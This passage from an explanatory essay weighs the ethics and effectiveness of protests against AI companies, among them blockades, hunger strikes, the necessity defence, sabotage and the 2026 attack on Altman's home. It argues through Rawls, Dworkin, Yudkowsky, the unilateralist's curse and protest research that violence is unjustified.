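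Ordinary political appeals had barely begun when the blockade took place, since the bill to ban superintelligence was still 19 months away. Rawls allowed that some cases are so extreme that people needn't try every legal method first, and extinction would surely be one if it were close. The blockade did little damage to general respect for the law because few people took part. But opponents of abortion who believe that clinics kill children could claim the same right to chain doors, and an AI campaigner who would deny them that right has to explain how the two cases differ.

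Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, considered a closer parallel in the 1980s, when Europeans blockaded bases to keep out American nuclear missiles. He distinguished protests against injustice to a minority from protests against a policy that the protesters think is a dangerous mistake for everyone. He thought protesters of the second kind might be justified in breaking the law to make the majority listen. He saw a much weaker case for breaking it to make the policy too burdensome to continue, because that replaces the majority's judgement of its own interests with the protesters'.

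By this standard, a blockade that gets AI into the news is easier to defend than one meant to stop OpenAI from working. Stop AI apparently wanted to do both. A member quoted by KQED said the blockades had won worldwide attention, and claimed a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". However, Dworkin was writing about a policy that elected governments had chosen. No electorate has voted to build superintelligence, and most of the people it might kill can't vote in the United States, so blockading OpenAI does less to override a democratic decision than blockading a missile base did.

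Stop AI has since begun protesting at San Francisco's City Hall. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn says that legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. Protesting there is closer to Rawls's view of civil disobedience as an appeal to fellow citizens and the people they elect.

### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices and refused food for 30 days. He wanted the company to stop its work. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London, where Trazzi asked DeepMind to promise to stop building more advanced models if the other leading companies did too. Gazetteer SF lists a Stop AI member's hunger strike outside Anthropic among the protests that won the group some media attention.

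Fasting on a public pavement is normally legal, so these strikes weren't civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, and they physically harmed no one except the strikers. But a hunger strike is more than a request, because it confronts its target with the prospect of somebody's death. Gandhi, who fasted many times, thought people should fast to reform those who loved them, not to extort concessions from an opponent. These strikes probably fail that test, because the chief executive of an AI company is closer to an opponent of the protesters than a friend.

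The ethics of a hunger strike depend partly on what the striker demands. DeepMind could have made the conditional promise Trazzi wanted without giving up much, and could have thought it reasonable even without a hunger strike. Meeting Reichstadter's demand would have ended Anthropic's main business. If companies gave in to such demands whenever someone was willing to starve, the people who cared least about their own lives would have the most influence. A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker sincerely holds a belief, but the belief may still be false.

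### The defence of necessity

Kaufmyn argued at her trial that she had to block the doors to prevent something worse, a defence known as necessity. A typical case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, defendants have to show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative and didn't create a greater danger than the one they avoided. They must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary, and they can't have done much to cause the emergency.

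The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a well-known critic of uncontrolled AI development, testified for the defence. The jury still convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* lists these as interfering with a business, trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to her lawyer, the judge later dismissed the business interference count on free speech grounds. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

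A jury might reasonably reject the defence without rejecting Russell's testimony. The defendants could have protested legally on the sidewalk a few feet away. Nobody could show that the danger was an emergency on that Saturday, and even if it was, locking one door for an afternoon would not have prevented it.

Courts have usually been hostile to protesters who plead necessity. In 1980 eight pacifists damaged missile parts at a factory in Pennsylvania, then waited for the police. They feared a nuclear war that could have killed hundreds of millions of people, but the state's highest court ruled that they could not use the defence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court went further and held that necessity can never excuse people who break one law to protest against a different law or policy, partly because they can always ask Congress to change it. This reasoning seems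 weak if a danger might arrive before Congress acts, but a protest could prevent few such dangers. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts.

Protesters have occasionally won in court. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had caused about £30,000 of damage at a coal power station. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, and they argued that they were protecting other people's property from climate change, a defence related to necessity. In 2018 a Boston judge found 13 pipeline protesters not responsible on grounds of necessity, though prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil offences.

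On Rawls's account, protesters address the public and hope to change its mind. The legal defence of necessity instead requires that the act itself would prevent the harm, as it would for the hiker in the cabin. The more a blockade resembles a speech, the weaker this defence becomes, but a blockade that actually shut down an industry would need much more justification than a speech. A protester can therefore be morally justified and still have no defence in court. Judges may reasonably prefer to convict such protesters and sentence them lightly, because otherwise the judges would have to rule on whose predictions of disaster are true.

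Necessity has rarely succeeded as a defense for killing. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although all of them might otherwise have starved. The court held that the need to survive did not make it lawful to kill an innocent person. The Crown commuted the sailors' death sentences to six months in prison.

### Damaging property

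Damaging property is more serious than a sit-in but less serious than attacking a person. The missile protesters of 1980 did their damage openly and accepted arrest, so they met most of Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. Some writers on climate change, notably Andreas Malm, defend sabotage that endangers nobody. But a machine's owner and the people who depend on it have rights, even though the machine doesn't. A cloud data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, as the Gulf outages in March 2026 showed, and an outsider usually can't tell which customers would suffer.

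Secret sabotage also can't work as an appeal to the public. It could only work by making AI development too expensive, which is the aim Dworkin thought hardest to justify. It probably wouldn't achieve even that, since the leading companies can afford to replace what they lose.

### The attack on Altman's home

The fire at Altman's gate broke out at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), police arrested a 20-year-old Texan soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, with penalties ranging from 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges.

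He pleaded not guilty in May (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Two days after the attack, somebody fired a shot from a car outside the house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. It describes the shooting as a separate incident and mentions no connection with AI.

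PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and the Future of Life Institute condemned the violence, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. The accused had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier, but this is weak evidence about the group because anyone could join the forum.

Stop AI also rejects violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that authorities linked to Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. Stop AI announced that it had expelled him and warned the police. Reporting one of its founders shows that the group takes nonviolence seriously, but the episode also suggests that no group can vouch for everyone who shares its fears.

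### Does believing in extinction commit people to violence?

After the attack, some opponents of AI regulation argued that the campaigners' beliefs would justify violence. They reasoned that if a few companies are about to kill eight billion people, anything that stops them is justified, so anyone who really believes this should be willing to attack the people responsible. Some critics conclude that the campaigners don't believe what they say, since nearly all of them are peaceful. Others conclude that nobody should say such things in public, in case somebody acts on them.

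Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* partly as a reply. He points out that a claim isn't false just because someone might use it to argue for violence. A doctor's diagnosis is no less accurate because the patient may do something terrible after hearing it.

His main answer is that unlawful violence couldn't stop AI. Companies want more AI chips than Nvidia can make, so if one developer collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Driving every AI company out of one city, or even one country, would protect nobody if a superintelligence could still emerge from a data centre in Iceland. He asks critics whether, if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters, they would conclude that nobody was ever going to build a superintelligence.

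He also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Many people in 1945 thought that if every country got the bomb, a nuclear war would eventually follow. They worked for treaties and inspections, and the bomb spread much more slowly than pessimists had expected. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, which would have done nothing about why countries wanted the bomb.

One commenter thinks Yudkowsky's remark about killing puppies to cure a child's cancer misses how an attacker reasons, because AI executives influence AI while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The commenter suggests imagining a parent who attacks smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from returning. This comparison is better, but it still doesn't support the attacker's case, because removing something that contributes to a general danger may not prevent the particular disaster the attacker fears.

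Yudkowsky contrasts such attacks with lawful force, which people can predict and avoid. But predictability can't be the whole difference. If an extremist published a list of forbidden jobs and threatened anyone who held one, AI researchers could predict the violence and avoid it by resigning. The violence would still be wrong, because the researchers would have had no say in the rule, no way to get it repealed and no judge to hear their side. Lawful force is better partly because people subject to it can have these protections, and it loses much of its advantage in countries where they don't.

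Yudkowsky accepts that campaigners have a duty to ask their supporters to stay peaceful, but he denies that they can succeed every time, since some people in any large population are mentally ill. If everyone stopped discussing a danger because a disturbed person might react badly, that person would in effect decide what a society could talk about. This argument seems right for warnings in general, but less so for every way of phrasing them. Mill's contrast between printing an accusation and shouting it to a mob applies here too. A speaker does nothing wrong by saying that AI may kill everyone and explaining which bill to support, but it is wrong to tell an angry crowd where an executive lives and that peaceful methods are hopeless.

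### Would it be wrong if it worked?

Saying that violence wouldn't work sounds like admitting that it would be fine if it did. Some readers took Yudkowsky's argument that way. He rejected that reading and referred them to his 2008 essay on rules against murder, but that essay also defends the rules by appealing to their results.

Suppose a father tells his son not to hit his sister because she is bigger and will hit back. The warning is true and may stop him, but it doesn't teach him why he shouldn't hit smaller children. Similarly, someone who objects to killing an AI researcher only because the company would replace her ignores the wrong done to the researcher herself.

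An AI researcher has a right not to be killed, and killing her violates that right whether or not it delays AI. Her work may make her liable to some penalties, but hardly to being killed by a stranger, because she contributes little to a danger that is itself uncertain. A security guard, or a child asleep in the researcher's home, has contributed even less, and an attack that harmed them would wrong them too, even if it slowed AI.

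Absolutists reject killing whether or not it would succeed. Threshold deontologists do consider whether it would succeed, but that is only one of the conditions a killing would have to meet. The evidence for attacking AI developers is also too weak, and less harmful methods remain, so an attack would be far from justified even if it could succeed.

Both arguments are worth making in public. Someone who has convinced himself that the stakes override ordinary morality may no longer listen to the argument that murder is wrong, but he may still listen to the argument that it wouldn't save anyone.

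### The unilateralist's curse

When many people could each take a drastic step alone, someone may take it even if nearly everyone correctly judges that they shouldn't. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose an act would be harmful, and 20 people independently consider it, each with a 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be right. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them acts is about 64%.

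| People who could act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

In a large enough group, someone is likely to make the mistake even if each person is very reliable. Far more than 1,000 people are frightened of AI, and if just 1,000 people each had a one in 1,000 chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them made it would be 63%.

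If the 20 people instead acted only when most of them agreed, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistake would drop below one in a billion. But their errors wouldn't be independent, because they read the same websites and talk to the same friends, so a majority could be wrong much more often. A vote would still protect them from the single most mistaken person. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that someone in this position defer to the group to some extent, for instance by asking what it would decide in a vote. Someone tempted by violence against AI developers can do this easily, because the leaders of the movement have already rejected violence.

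The curse is a stronger objection to acting alone when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. It doesn't rule out acting alone altogether, since then no employee could report a fraud that her colleagues had decided to ignore. If protesters wrongly chain a company's entrance shut, the company can cut the chain and lose only an afternoon, which is one reason to judge civil disobedience more leniently than violence. The curse applies to AI developers too. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a deadly system to be safe, the chance that at least one would release it would also be 64%.

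### What protest achieves

Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, especially where the police function well. The most famous figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They included only large campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

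This doesn't prove that nonviolence caused the difference. People may resort to violence mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, and those campaigns would then fail more often even if they stayed peaceful. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences, but nobody can do so completely. Critics add that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included some rioting. Chenoweth later found that both kinds of campaign had become less successful, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones succeeding after 2010.

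The campaigns also had a very different aim from a ban on superintelligence, which has to work in every country that could build it. Chenoweth noticed that movements hardly ever failed once 3.5% of the population took part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. About 20 protesters came when Stop AI announced Kaufmyn's sentence outside City Hall.

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied a case closer to ordinary democratic politics, the Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about two percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violence, he looked at the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, comparing rainy places with drier ones. Rain keeps people indoors, so the rainy places had less rioting for reasons unrelated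 to local politics. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which was probably enough to decide that year's election.

This design gives better evidence of cause and effect than a count of campaigns does, but it assumes that the rain affected the vote only through the riots, and the range is wide. Other riots have had different effects. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that Los Angeles voters became more supportive of spending on public schools after the 1992 riot. Neither case involved an attack on a named person by someone acting alone.

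Experiments can isolate the effect of violence more cleanly. Participants typically read a news story that describes a protest as violent or nonviolent, then say how much they support the cause. Seyed Nima Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Nonviolence raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. Violence had an effect of −0.04, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12, so the experiments don't show whether it slightly helps or hurts.

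The experiments measure how people feel a few minutes after reading an article, and those feelings may not last and don't by themselves change laws. The experiments also leave out fear. One critic among Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a violent group may get its way by intimidating people who dislike it, and may later persuade historians to leave out how it won. Others cited the American Revolution as an example of violence succeeding, and one reader replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to countries with working police. Another reader, who had reviewed the research, was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires.

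Yudkowsky goes further and says the attack has already harmed his cause. He notes that some AI enthusiasts had taunted campaigners for being too timid to use violence, and he thinks they would never have done so unless they expected violence to help their own side. That expectation could be wrong, but campaigners who are unsure whether violence would work should still be wary of advice from people who want them to fail.

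Peaceful disruption is harder to assess. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported in 2020 that blocking roads or damaging property made people in their experiments less supportive of a movement. In other experiments, by Brent Simpson and colleagues, a radical group's tactics made a moderate group in the same movement look more reasonable and increased support for the moderate group. Stop AI's blockades could therefore damage its own reputation while helping PauseAI's. The blockades also brought the argument about extinction before a jury, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, thinks Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks, however, had a large and disciplined movement behind her and was protesting an injustice that everyone on the bus could see.

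### If governments refuse to act

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that AI companies have enough money to block any bill, and asked what should happen when lawmakers refuse to act. If only law can prevent extinction and no law is coming, Yudkowsky's argument may seem to leave people with nothing to do but wait to die.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who live under a government give up the right to enforce justice themselves, but may still defend themselves when there is no time to appeal to a judge. He also thought they could resist a government that had left them no one to appeal to. Nelson Mandela defended the African National Congress's turn to sabotage on similar grounds at his trial in 1964. Black South Africans couldn't vote, and the government had banned their organisations and answered peaceful protest with force. Even then, he said, the movement had chosen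 sabotage because it did not involve killing people.

Opponents of superintelligence in a democracy can vote, publish, sue, strike and stand for office. They still have recourse if they fail to persuade other citizens, especially since those citizens face the same danger and have as much right to judge it. They also haven't clearly lost, because Congress has not voted on the ban. If lobbyists kept the question from reaching a vote, campaigners would have a much better case for civil disobedience, including blockades and mass refusals to work. People outside the United States have a stronger complaint because they can't vote there, but they can press their own governments to negotiate.

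Employees of AI companies have more power than most protesters. Yudkowsky thinks a company would quickly replace any one researcher who quit, but it could not so easily replace several hundred of its best staff if they all stopped work on the same day. Such a strike would put heavy pressure on the company without hurting anyone, and the strikers would mainly be withholding their own labor.

Suppose all of this fails, and a person becomes convinced that everybody will soon die. An absolutist would say that he still may not kill. A threshold deontologist could allow an exception if the person knew that the danger was real, had no other way to prevent it and could end it for good with one act. But nobody opposing AI is in that position. The danger is disputed, lawful methods remain, and no attack by a private person could remove the knowledge and the chips from every country that has them. Anyone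 who believes he meets these conditions has far more reason to doubt his judgement than to act on it.
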